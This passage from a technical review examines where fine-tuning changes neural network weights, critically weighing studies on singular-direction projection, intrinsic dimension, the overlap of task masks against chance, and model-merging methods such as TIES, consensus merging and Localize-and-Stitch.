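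For the 1.5B model, the rewiring matrices take 9 million numbers to store, equal to 0.58% of the model's weight count. That percentage measures only storage, and the rebuilt update can change every entry of every attention and feed-forward matrix. The storage is small only because the base model supplies $U$ and $V$. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had to store the smaller models in FP16 because bfloat16 would have rounded away some of the small changes.

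### Do the base model's directions matter?

If a weight matrix is square and has full rank, its singular vectors span the whole space, so $UU^\top$ and $VV^\top$ are both the identity and any update can be written exactly as $UMV^\top$. Projecting an update onto the base model's directions therefore restricts it only if some of those directions are dropped, and a fit to the full set is not evidence of anything specific to that update.

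Zhang, Yu and colleagues appear to have kept all the directions of the base matrix, although the published algorithm mentions keeping only the top ones. With 1% of the directions, the rewiring matrices of the 1.5B model would hold about 44,000 numbers, not 9 million. If so, the projection affects only matrices that are not square. For example, the output of a feed-forward matrix that expands 1,536 numbers to 8,960 can span at most 1,536 independent directions, and the projection removes any part of the update whose output would fall outside them.

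In control experiments, Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept the strongest 1% of the update but skipped the projection. The 1.5B model was about as accurate on single answers as with the projection, and the 32B model scored 75.5% on AIME 2025 without it and 75.2% with it. The low rank of the useful change seems to account for most of the accuracy, rather than its alignment with the base model.

They argue that the projection helps when a model gets many attempts at each problem. With 256 attempts, the projected 1.5B model solved 26 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once, while the full model solved 25. On AIME 2025, the 32B model solved 93.3% of the problems within 32 attempts with the projection and 86.7% without it. These differences amount to one problem and two problems, which is weak evidence for a claim about how reasoning works.

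Projecting onto random directions instead gave 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 40.2% for SAR, so the choice of directions matters. Keeping only the diagonal of $M$ gave 30.7%, below the starting model's score, and keeping only the off-diagonal entries gave 38.5%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that reasoning comes from new connections. However, the diagonal of a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix holds only 1,536 of its 2.4 million entries, and almost any update would lose its effect without the rest.

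The approach's inventors also report limits. JustRL, a 1.5B model trained for more than 4,000 steps, scored about 52% on AIME 2024 but only about 43% after projection. Reinforcement learning on code also fitted the base model's directions less well, unless the model had first learned to program from examples. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that such training adds behaviour the base model lacks.

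If SAR keeps the whole set of base directions, it is consistent with the finding by Zhu and colleagues that reinforcement learning avoids a matrix's strongest patterns, because the set also includes the weak directions. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the half of the weights most closely tied to the strongest patterns, the model learned more slowly than with any of their other masks. PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the strongest patterns, was no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

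### Merging with a projected update

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also used SAR to combine two specialists, adding the projected update of a mathematics model to a programming model trained from the same starting point. At 1.5 billion weights, the merged model scored 43.4% on AIME 2024 and 32.3% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The mathematics specialist scored 40.3% and 27.2%, and the programming specialist 39.5% and 31.8%. TIES, a merging method that drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts, scored 42.1% and 31.4%.

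These two specialists are easy to merge because the programming specialist had already gained almost as much on AIME as the mathematics specialist. At 14 billion weights, the merged model beat the better specialist by 0.1 points in mathematics and 2.4 in programming, but a combination of DARE and TIES did better in programming.

The evidence that the projection caused the improvement is weak. Without the projection, the 1.5B merge reportedly scored 36.25% in mathematics and solved 63.33% of the problems within 32 attempts. Both figures are identical to those reported for a merge that averages the two full updates, and the programming score is identical to SAR's. This may be a coincidence, but a copying error seems at least as likely.

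### Intrinsic dimension and rank-one adapters

The idea that training needs only a few directions is older than the work on grafting. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks that could move only within a small random subspace. Applied to fine-tuning, the weights are

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + P z,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random matrix and training adjusts only the short list $z$. Each number in $z$ moves nearly all the weights at once. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $z$ that reaches a chosen level of performance, usually 90% of that of full training. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that about 200 numbers were enough for RoBERTa on MRPC, the test of paraphrases. The threshold is lenient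 there, since about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases and a model that always answers "yes" already does fairly well.

Training a subset of the weights is a special case of the same formula, in which each column of $P$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Panigrahi and colleagues found that ten times as much training data required a region only three times as large. They saw a possible link to intrinsic dimension and suggest that each task has its own. That number would measure how many dimensions a task needs but would not locate the skill in the weights, because the directions in $P$ are random and other random directions would have worked about as well.

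Rank-one LoRA adapters are a less random way to train few directions. On a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such an adapter trains 8,192 numbers and can change all 16.8 million entries. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which rank-one adapters matched full reinforcement learning. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a single rank-one adapter on narrowly harmful advice, and the model also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. As with sparse training, success with a rank-one adapter doesn't show where ordinary fine-tuning would have made the change.

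### "Where" depends on the coordinates

Which component a fine-tuning update appears to change can depend on how the network's weights are written. In models that normalize a vector just before each attention or feed-forward layer, as Llama and Qwen models do, one can multiply the normalization gains into the next matrices and set the gains themselves to 1 without changing the outputs. An update that changed one gain would then appear as a change to a whole column in each of those matrices, and layer normalization would appear unchanged.

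Zhu and colleagues rewrote weights in a similar way when they applied matching rotations to the value and output matrices of attention heads. A head in RoBERTa-base has 64 channels, so a rotation can spread an update to one value weight across 64 weights without changing what the model computes. The update's rank, the strengths of its patterns and its layer stay the same.

The choice of coordinates still matters. The nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the outputs. Training also depends on the coordinates, because Adam scales the step for each stored weight and bfloat16 rounds each one separately.

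A statement such as "0.01% of the weights hold the skill" therefore depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, while statements about layers or the number of directions are unaffected by these rotations. One could measure how much the coordinates matter by applying the same rotation to the pretrained and fine-tuned models and searching for a mask again. Both models would behave exactly as before, so if the new mask needed many more weights, the change of coordinates alone would explain the increase.

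## Overlap between regions and transfer across tasks

If fine-tuning stores different skills in different places, masks for different tasks should select mostly different weights. Panigrahi et al. and He et al. both report this, with somewhat more overlap between related tasks. But the amount of overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much random masks, or two masks for the same task, would overlap.

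Two tasks can be related in different ways, and evidence of one relationship is not evidence of the others. Their regions may contain the same weights (shared positions), and fine-tuning may change those weights in the same direction (shared values). Grafting one task's region may also improve performance on the other task (transfer of performance).

### Measuring overlap against chance

For two regions $A$ and $B$, the one-sided overlap $|A \cap B|/|A|$ is the share of $A$'s weights that also belong to $B$. Jaccard similarity divides the same intersection by the number of weights in either region. If random masks select shares $p$ and $q$ of all the weights, they have a share $pq$ in common. The one-sided overlap of $A$ is then $pq/p = q$, the density of the other region, and the Jaccard similarity is

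$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

When both densities equal $s$, this becomes $s/(2-s)$, the formula that described random trainable masks. It gives about 0.5% at a density of 1%, but 23% at a density of 37%.

He et al. call Jaccard similarities below 5% minimal, but 5% is ten times the chance level for their 1% masks. Jaccard similarity also gives a lower figure than one-sided overlap, the share of one mask's weights that are also in the other. In RoBERTa-base, two masks of 850,000 weights each with a Jaccard similarity of 5% share about 81,000 weights, or 9.5% of each mask, while random masks would share about 8,500.

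Even that comparison assumes that every weight is equally likely to be selected. Suppose instead that weight $i$ has probability $p_i$ of entering each mask, and that the two masks are otherwise independent. The expected number of shared weights is $\sum p_i^2$ and the expected size of each mask is $\sum p_i$, so the one-sided overlap is about

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p},$$

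where $\bar p$ is the average probability. The first term is the simple chance level. The second is positive whenever some weights are likelier choices than others, even if the two tasks have nothing else in common. If two 1% masks draw all their weights at random from the same tenth of the network, they share 10% of their weights, and their Jaccard similarity is 5.3%.

Learned masks favour certain components, above all layer normalization. If two 1% masks for RoBERTa-base both included all 36,864 normalization weights and the rest were chosen at random, their Jaccard similarity would be about 2.7%. The effect is larger for very sparse masks. If two 8,500-weight regions each had half their weights in normalization, they would share about 490 weights by chance, or 5.8% of each region, compared with 0.01% if all their weights were chosen at random from the whole network.

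A fairer baseline would shuffle each mask within each component of each layer, keeping the number of selected weights in each component fixed. Overlap above this baseline would mean that the masks share more individual weights than their concentration in the same components would explain.

### Sentiment tasks share weights and directions

He et al. compared masks from twelve RoBERTa models, each fine-tuned on a different language task. Most pairs had Jaccard similarities below 5%. The few above 10% came from the four sentiment tasks: SST-2 and MR (film reviews), CR (customer reviews) and MPQA (news articles). Masks for the other tasks also concentrate in normalization parameters, so that can't explain the higher overlap in these pairs. The sentiment masks might overlap more because they concentrate in the same layers, since the layers vary between tasks.

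The sentiment models also changed their shared weights in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. These values must mainly reflect the shared weights, because a Jaccard similarity of 10% means that each mask shares only 18% of its weights with the other. If all the selected weights had changed by similar amounts, the cosine over the complete masked updates could not exceed 0.18. He and colleagues warn that a high cosine is misleading when the overlap is small.

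Still, the agreement is informative because the models were trained separately and could have moved the same weights in opposite directions. The agreement is consistent with a shared sentiment skill, though something simpler that the tasks share could also contribute. In prompt-based fine-tuning, two tasks may use the same template and answer words, in which case both models have to learn the same mapping to those words.

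For image classification, He and colleagues report that eight 1% masks together cover only about 7% of the CLIP model's weights, which they attribute to minimal overlap. Masks with no overlap at all would cover 8%, and random ones would cover

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%.$$

So the learned masks overlap more than random masks. If nearly all the overlaps involve only two masks, a coverage of exactly 7% implies an average Jaccard similarity of about 2%, almost four times the chance level. This estimate is rough because the 7% is rounded.

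### One task's graft on another task

Panigrahi and colleagues also tested whether the region for one task helps with other tasks. They fine-tuned one RoBERTa-base model with SGD on eight datasets together, covering inference between sentences, sentiment, paraphrases and classification. The model was about as accurate as models trained on single tasks. They then learned a separate mask for each task over this model's weight update, starting from an empty mask.

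They scored each graft by its relative gain, its improvement over the pretrained model's accuracy divided by the multi-task model's improvement. This is the recovery formula, except that the region may come from a different task. The same relative gain can mean very different numbers of accuracy points on different tasks. In the single-task results, using random grafts as a stand-in for the pretrained model, fine-tuning added about 37 points on QNLI but only 14.5 on SST-2. One extra point would be less than 3% of the gain on QNLI and about 7% on SST-2.

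The regions for different tasks overlapped little, but those for SST-2 and CR overlapped more than most, as did those for the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. Grafts also transferred between the tasks in each of these pairs. Most grafts helped only with their own task and a few closely related ones. A multi-task model trained with AdamW showed the same general pattern.

Transfer between paraphrase tasks was less consistent. The region for MRPC (sentence pairs) helped with QQP (question pairs), but the region for QQP did not help with MRPC. The number of shared weights is the same in both directions, so it alone can't explain the asymmetry. Transfer also depends on the rest of each region and on what the other task requires. The QNLI region also helped with QQP. The researchers suggest this is probably because both tasks contain questions.

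All the grafts take their values from one model, so a weight in two regions has the same value in both grafts. The experiment therefore tests whether regions share positions and whether performance transfers, but not whether separately trained models would learn the same values for the shared weights.

Overlap also depends on how the search begins. When Panigrahi and colleagues started every task's search from the same set of most-moved weights, the regions overlapped more, and the differences in transfer between tasks became less clear. Some of the overlap in such searches comes from the shared starting set rather than from the tasks.

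### Joining several regions

For each of five groups of tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues grafted every weight that belonged to at least one task's region. These grafts kept around 70% of the multi-task model's gains on the group's tasks and related ones, but not on others. Ten further gradient steps on the group's combined loss raised this to around 80%, with little effect on unrelated tasks.

Joining the regions works even though the search for each mask was independent of the others. The missing 30% is understandable, because each search tested its region with almost every other weight at its pretrained value, and adding a second region changes some of those weights. Joining these regions has an advantage over merging separately trained models, because training had already fitted all the regions' values together in a single model.

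They also used regions to reduce forgetting when a model learns tasks one after another. They first found a region for each task in a separate run. They then trained a shared model on QNLI, AG News and SST-2 in turn, updating only the weights in the current task's region that were not in any earlier task's region. To test the model on a task, they grafted that task's region together with the regions of the tasks before it.

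| Training method | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary training in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Training in sequence with regions | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

The QNLI score follows largely from the design, because later training never changes the QNLI region and the test resets everything outside it to the pretrained values. The table also shows that the model can learn later tasks well while earlier regions stay frozen. That doesn't require the regions to be special, since models can also learn many tasks by training small random subsets of their weights. Random regions would have been a useful control. The method also requires knowing which task is being tested, because each task has its own grafted model.

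### Why reinforcement learning runs change the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues compared a different kind of region, the set of all weights that reinforcement learning visibly changed. They ran DPO twice from the same Tulu model with different random seeds, and again with different training data. As a harder test, they compared a DPO run with a published PRIME model that started from the same weights but differed in seed, data and algorithm.

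In the table, overlap is the share of the sparser run's changed weights that the other run also changed. The last column rescales it so that 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% is complete overlap.

| Difference between runs | Densities | Overlap | Chance | Overlap beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% and 36.7% | 60.5% | 36.7% | 38% |
| Data | 14.6% and 36.7% | 67.1% | 36.7% | 48% |
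| Seed, data and algorithm | 12.9% and 23.0% | 59.1% | 23.0% | 47% |

When the data differ, the runs share 26.7% of the positions updated in the denser run, compared with 14.6% expected by chance. When everything differs, they share 33.2%, compared with 12.9% by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the starting model contains a partly transferable subnetwork, and suggest that developers could find it with an algorithm that needs little compute and reuse it in one that needs more.

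Oddly, changing only the seed gives the least overlap beyond chance, possibly because the two runs that differ only in seed changed so many weights. Each changed more than a third of them, probably including many that change in some runs but not in others. Sparser runs may change only the weights that change most easily. The figures therefore can't be used to rank the influence of seed, data and algorithm.

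Unequal probabilities could even produce the whole effect. Suppose half the weights have a 66% chance of changing visibly in any run, and the other half a 7% chance. The average density is 36.5%, and two otherwise independent runs overlap by

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.66^2 + 0.5 \times 0.07^2}{0.365} \approx 60\%,$$

almost exactly the result for different seeds. Rounding to bfloat16 could create such a division, because small weights need less movement before their stored values change.

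Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models trained by reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. In the thirteenth block of layers, the Jaccard similarity between their changed weights averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, while chance would give 0.37 to 0.47. They calculated chance separately for each matrix, which removes the effect of some components changing more than others, but not the effect of weight size within a matrix.

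The five models were trained on different material, some on mathematics, some on code and some on a broad mixture, so the overlap in which weights changed is poor evidence of where any one skill sits. Zhu and colleagues interpret the overlap as a bias of the pretrained model, largely independent of the data. Either that bias or simple rounding would make runs on unrelated tasks change the same weights.

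### The same weights can move in different directions

Updates at the same positions don't necessarily have similar values. *Sparsity Curse* compared two pairs of models, each pair trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics from the same starting point, and found that the two updates in each pair were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity near zero) in almost every layer. One of these models, DeepScaleR, is also among the five whose changed positions Zhu and colleagues compared.

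Suppose two runs each change the same number of weights by equal amounts and share 60% of the positions. The cosine similarity between their updates is 0.6 if every shared weight moves in the same direction in both runs, but zero if half of the shared weights move in opposite directions. We could therefore infer almost nothing about the direction of change from the shared positions alone.

According to the paper, updates differ between independent runs because the runs find different shortcuts to the same skill. But much of each update may be drift that has little effect on the output, and this drift would differ between runs even if the useful part were the same. Cosine similarity can't distinguish between these explanations because it weights each change by its size, regardless of its effect on the output.

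Two studies from October 2026 show that similarity in weights can differ greatly from similarity in behaviour. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) fine-tuned three CLIP-type models on satellite images and on textures, with three seeds each. For the same model and task, the low-rank updates from two seeds had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.24, but the changes they made to the match between images and text prompts agreed at 0.93 to 0.97.

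*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) found an even wider gap among 15 seeds of a network adapted to predict brain activity. The weight updates from two seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.026. The changes they caused in a single module's output had an agreement of 0.151, but agreement rose to between 0.74 and 0.82 by the final layer, and the changes in the predictions had a correlation of 0.934.

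The paper attributes the near-zero cosine to the form of the adapters. As in LoRA, each update is a product $BA$, and here $A$ starts at random values and changes little during training. Different seeds therefore confine their updates to different random directions, whatever the network learns. Full fine-tuning doesn't have this restriction, so its updates may be more similar across seeds. Still, the result shows that dissimilar weights do not always mean dissimilar skills. Adewuyi and colleagues' tests of random trainable masks support the same conclusion, since the masks overlapped only at the chance level and the network learned the task with nearly all of them.

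### How much do two masks for one task overlap?

Suppose masks for two tasks have a Jaccard similarity of 5%. If masks from repeated runs of one task have a similarity of 60%, the tasks probably use different regions. If masks from repeated runs have a similarity of only 6%, the low overlap between tasks mostly reflects how variable the masks are.

Panigrahi and colleagues come closest to making this comparison. They mention heavy overlap between regions from different training sets but give no figures for it. They used the same random seed for every fine-tuning run, so their remark covers changes in the examples but not in the seed. The similarities that He and colleagues report are between different tasks.

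A full comparison would vary one thing at a time. Repeating the mask search on one fine-tuned model would show whether the search finds the same region twice. Repeating the fine-tuning with a new seed, and then with new examples, would show how much the weight update itself varies. If repeated searches on the same model gave very different masks that all restored the skill, the model would contain several sufficient regions for one task, and low overlap between two tasks would no longer be evidence that their skills are separate.

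Related methods give a rough idea of how much overlap to expect. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) pruned image classifiers that started from identical weights and learned the same task, but used different rules for choosing which examples to label. Their masks soon diverged sharply, though the overlap between them stayed well above the 2.6% expected by chance for masks that keep 5% of the weights.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits, sets of model components and connections that carry out a behaviour on given inputs. Circuits for variants of one task had average Jaccard similarities of 0.30 to 0.66 between their top 5% of connections. These figures don't carry over directly to weight masks, but they show that circuits can differ substantially even between variants of one task.

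They also show that overlap predicts transfer poorly. In a task that requires tracking which attributes belong to which entity, the circuits for two variants had a similarity of 0.46. On one variant, its own circuit scored 93% for faithfulness to the model's behaviour and the other variant's circuit scored 39%, a loss of 54 points. In the opposite direction, the score fell only 12 points, from 108% to 96%. This asymmetry is like the one between MRPC and QQP.

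Another weak point is judging which tasks "should" overlap. *Double-Scoring* (2026) learned masks for several medical-imaging tasks over one frozen model and reports that similar tasks have similar masks. For example, the mask for breast cancer diagnosis from ultrasound overlaps more with the mask for skin lesion classification than with the one for retinal disease classification from optical scans. But one could equally have expected the ultrasound and retinal tasks to be closer, because both use cross-sectional scans, while the skin task uses surface images. Researchers could measure task similarity before comparing masks, for instance by how much training on one task improves accuracy on the other, so that they don't choose the explanation after seeing the overlap.

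## Merging models through their located regions

If different skills depend on small regions with little overlap, it should be possible to copy several regions into one model. Model merging combines fine-tuned models by arithmetic on their weights, without training on all the tasks together. He et al. found that merging small regions usually works better than adding up full weight updates. However, the merged models perform well below separate fine-tuned models, even when the regions have no weights in common.

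### Task arithmetic and interference

The simplest method is task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced. It adds the weight updates for $n$ tasks to the pretrained weights they all started from:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau_i.$$

Developers usually choose the scale $\alpha$ by testing several values on validation data. Setting $\alpha = 1/n$ gives plain averaging. Take two updates to a model with four weights:

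$$\tau_1 = (0.4,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0), \qquad \tau_2 = (-0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.1).$$

Their average is $(0.15,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.05)$. The first model's largest change shrinks from 0.4 to 0.15, because averaging halves it and the second model moved the same weight slightly the other way. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traces interference to these two causes: unimportant changes dilute important ones, and changes with opposite signs cancel.

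Tasks can also interfere when fine-tuning changes different weights for each one. Suppose a model computes the score $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and answers with its sign, and both weights start at zero. Task A has the input $(1, 0.5)$ and the correct sign is positive, so fine-tuning raises $w_1$ to 1. Task B has the input $(0, 1)$ and the correct sign is negative, so fine-tuning lowers $w_2$ to −3. Each model is right on its own task, but the merged weights $(1, -3)$ give task A a score of −0.5, and scaling them by any positive $\alpha$ leaves that score negative.

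Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, tested this in a real network. They fine-tuned a CLIP model separately on eight image-classification tasks, training a different random eighth of the weights for each. Merging the models with task arithmetic lowered their average accuracy from 89.8% to 68.8%. When they trained all the weights for every task, merging lowered the average from 92.8% to 71.5%. The relative loss was almost the same, so keeping the updates in separate places did not prevent interference.

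### TIES: electing a sign

TIES (for "trim, elect sign and merge") builds the merged update in three steps:

1. Keep only the largest changes in each update, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Average the nonzero changes that have this sign, and ignore the others.

TIES then multiplies the result by a scale $\alpha$ and adds it to the pretrained weights. If TIES keeps half of each update in the example, the trimmed updates are $(0.4, 0, 0.2, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5, 0.4, 0)$. All the totals are positive or zero, so the merged update is $(0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0)$ before scaling. If the second model had changed the third weight by −0.4, the total would be −0.2, so TIES would use −0.4 and discard the first model's change to that weight.

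On seven language tasks with the model T5-large, TIES averaged 76.9%, compared with 73.3% for task arithmetic and 88.8% for separate models. With the smaller T5-base, TIES led task arithmetic by only 0.7 points. Yadav and colleagues also tested TIES with one step removed at a time. For T5-base, removing the trimming lowered the score by 1.5 points, removing the sign election lowered it by 1.4, and fixing the scale at 1 lowered it by 2.5. The overall size of the merged update therefore mattered more than either trimming or sign election alone.

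The signs do contain useful information. In one experiment, Yadav and colleagues merged models trained separately on eleven tasks, where training changed only a few vectors that rescale activations. Ordinary TIES averaged 66.4%. When they took the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the average rose to 72.0%, close to that model's own 73.1%. But joint training had already found directions that suit all the tasks, and separate updates don't reveal them.

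A sign conflict is also poor evidence that two skills differ, because Yadav and colleagues found such conflicts even between models fine-tuned on the same task.

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) says that trimming addresses noise accumulated during fine-tuning. As evidence, Yadav and colleagues report that keeping only the largest 20% of changes preserves performance. This shows that the large changes are sufficient, but the small ones could still contain a second copy of the skill.

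### Consensus merging: keeping weights that several tasks use

Wang and colleagues start from the summed update, $\tau_{\text{sum}} = \sum_i \tau_i$, and ask which of its entries resemble each task's own update. For task $t$, using an entry of the sum leaves an error of $|\tau_{\text{sum}} - \tau_t|$, while dropping it leaves an error of $|\tau_t|$. Their method, TALL-masks, keeps the entry when using it gives the smaller error:

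$$m_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |\tau_t| \ge \lambda_t\,|\tau_{\text{sum}} - \tau_t|, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The factor $\lambda_t$ adjusts how strict the mask is, and the researchers choose it using validation data. In the example, $\tau_{\text{sum}} = (0.3,\ 0.6,\ 0.6,\ 0.1)$. With $\lambda_t = 0.4$, the masks are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 1)$.

Applying a task's mask to the summed update produces a model for that task alone. Across 20 image tasks, these models averaged 90.6%, compared with 91.3% for the original fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues conclude that merging preserves the information about each task, but interference stops the model from using it. However, they compute each mask from the task's own update, so the mask itself adds back some of that information. One bit per weight can hold a lot of information about a task, as *BitDelta* showed by storing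 only the signs of an update.

To get one model for all the tasks, Wang and colleagues count how many masks include each weight. They call weights in no mask "catastrophic". They call weights in exactly one mask "selfish", because changing them helps one task and may disturb all the others. Consensus merging removes both groups from the summed update and scales what is left. In the example, only the third weight is in both masks, so the result before scaling is $(0, 0, 0.6, 0)$.

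On 20 image tasks with a larger CLIP model, this raised the accuracy of task arithmetic from 74.0% to 78.9%. The pretrained model scored 65.1% and the separate fine-tuned models 94.7%, so the merged model kept 47% of the gain from fine-tuning, up from 30%.

The best rule for removing weights depends on how the updates were merged. For task arithmetic, it usually helped to remove weights in exactly one mask as well as those in none. For TIES, it was better to remove only those in none. Wang and colleagues explain that TIES leaves more weights in exactly one mask, so removing them all discards too many important changes. Whether a weight is "selfish" therefore depends partly on the merging method, not just on the skill.

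### Localize-and-Stitch: keeping each task's region

*Localize-and-Stitch* uses the learned masks described earlier, which select about 1% of the weights for each task. Where only one mask selects a weight, the merged model takes that task's full change. Where several masks meet, it takes the average of their changes:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \gamma_i' \odot \tau_i, \qquad \gamma_i'[k] = \frac{\gamma_i[k]}{\sum_j \gamma_j[k]},$$

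where $k$ is the position of a weight and $\gamma_i'[k]$ is zero if no mask selects it. There is no scale to tune. If the masks in the example are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, the first two weights keep their full changes and the third gets the average of 0.2 and 0.4.

| Rule | Merged update |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (0.15, 0.3, 0.3, 0.05) |
| TIES, top half, scale 1 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0) |
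| Consensus merging, scale 0.5 | (0, 0, 0.3, 0) |
| Stitching | (0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0) |

TIES and stitching give the same result here because the masks happen to select the largest changes, and both changes to the third weight are positive.

He and colleagues merged twelve RoBERTa models for language tasks and eight CLIP models for image tasks. The table gives average scores. RegMean is designed to preserve each layer's outputs, and AdaMerging learns a separate scale for every layer and task from the unlabelled test set.

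| Method | 12 language tasks | 8 vision tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Plain averaging | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Task arithmetic, tuned | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| TIES, tuned | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| RegMean | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| AdaMerging | 63.7 | 80.1 |
| Stitching, largest 5% of changes | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Stitching, learned 1% masks | 75.9 | 79.9 |

Stitching with learned masks had the best language score and did about the same as AdaMerging on images, where AdaMerging took about 15 times as long to run. Stitching's lead over task arithmetic was larger when the tasks were unrelated. It scored 83.1% against 80.2% on four unrelated tasks, and 88.0% against 87.8% on four sentiment tasks.

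The version that keeps the largest 5% of changes needs no labelled data. When He and colleagues ran TIES on the same top 5%, it averaged 51.0% on the language tasks. They blame the sign election for discarding one task's changes where two tasks change the same weight. But they report using a scale of 0.4 for TIES without validation data, whereas Yadav and colleagues recommend 1 and stitching uses the full changes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the election from that of the scale. With 20% of the changes, tuning the scale raised TIES only from 60.0% to 62.1%, so a poor scale is unlikely to explain the whole gap at that density.

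The test on GPT-2 XL is weak evidence that stitching beats plain averaging. Stitching averaged 36.7% over three benchmarks, against 34.4% for plain averaging and 41.1% for the separate models. But on MMLU, all the merged models scored between 23.2% and 25.6%, about the same as guessing. On TruthfulQA, stitching with learned masks scored 38.8%, the lowest of any method. Stitching's lead over plain averaging comes mainly from ARC, the school science test, where it scored 46.7% against 40.6%.

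### Storage and pretrained ability

A small region takes little storage. He and colleagues reduced each RoBERTa model from about 650 megabytes to 7, not counting one shared copy of the pretrained model. This matches the size expected for about 850,000 changed values, since each value takes 4 bytes and its position takes roughly another 4.

TALL-masks store one summed update, plus one bit per weight for each task. For 20 CLIP models, this cut storage from 57.0 to 8.2 gigabits. The masks select far more weights than the located regions do, but the extra storage per task is similar. By the same estimate of 8 bytes per selected weight, a region covering 1% of the weights takes 0.64 bits per model weight, compared with 1 bit for a TALL-mask. An advantage of storing regions is that developers can add or remove one without recomputing the others.

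Changing few weights should also help a model keep its earlier abilities. The eight stitched vision regions change only about 7% of CLIP's weights. CLIP can classify ImageNet images without fine-tuning, and He and colleagues found that their merged model kept more of this ability than the other merged models did.

That advantage did not carry over to larger language models. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well merged models retained general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation. Stitching with learned masks kept 87.8% of the base models' scores on average, ranking sixth of nine methods. TIES kept 91.7% and plain averaging 91.0%, even though averaging changes almost every weight. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Averaging makes each change small, while stitching keeps its selected changes at full size.

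### Tests on larger language models

*MergeBench* is the broadest comparison of these rules on language models, but it is not independent because it shares a first author with *Localize-and-Stitch*. It covers eight Llama and Gemma base models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned each one into five specialists, for instruction following, mathematics, several languages, code and safety. They then merged the five and divided each of the merged model's scores by the matching specialist's score.

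| Method | Average share of specialists' scores |
|---|---|
| Stitching, learned masks | 89.7% |
| Stitching, largest changes | 89.1% |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 87.6% |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2% |
| RegMean | 86.9% |
| TIES | 84.8% |
| Plain averaging | 83.1% |
| DARE | 83.1% |

Learned masks have the highest average score but are the best method on only two of the eight base models. The choice of base model matters much more than the choice among the leading methods. Stitching with learned masks reaches 74.6% with the pretrained Llama model of 3 billion weights and 96.1% with the instruction-tuned version. As with grafts, these percentages include what the base model could already do, so they overstate how much of the specialists' training the merged model kept.

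The version without labelled data originally kept 5% to 10% of the changes. In *MergeBench*, it needed more than 10%, and the search covered values up to 50%. *MergeBench* suggests that larger models spread knowledge over more of their weights. The optimizer could also explain the difference, because these specialists were trained with AdamW, while the RoBERTa models behind the 5% figure were trained with SGD. Panigrahi and colleagues had found that AdamW could prevent sparse grafts in RoBERTa.

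Other recent work leaves open which rule is best. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) covers task arithmetic and TIES but omits Consensus merging, on the grounds that such methods probably perform like simple averaging at large scale or rely on domain-specific heuristics. In *MergeBench*, Consensus merging beat plain averaging by 4.5 points but task arithmetic by only 0.4. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) still uses task masks and a consensus mask, but combines them with a merging step that accounts for how far each task's loss lags behind.

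He, Zeng and colleagues found that models trained on all five kinds of data together generally did better on those tasks than merged models, at least when the tasks didn't conflict and the data were well balanced.

### Adding skills one at a time

Stitching suits a model that must gain skills over time, because each new task needs only its own mask, whereas methods with a tuned scale require retuning. He et al. began with two sentiment tasks and added four others one by one. The stitched model outperformed the other merging methods and a model trained on the tasks in sequence throughout. The order in which tasks are added doesn't affect the final model, because the stitching formula treats all tasks alike.

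Panigrahi and colleagues' sequential training by region, described earlier, kept QNLI accuracy at 86.5%, compared with 67.5% for ordinary sequential training. It requires storing only about 5,000 changed weights per task. But it gives each task its own grafted model, so it avoids the interference from later tasks that can affect a single stitched model.

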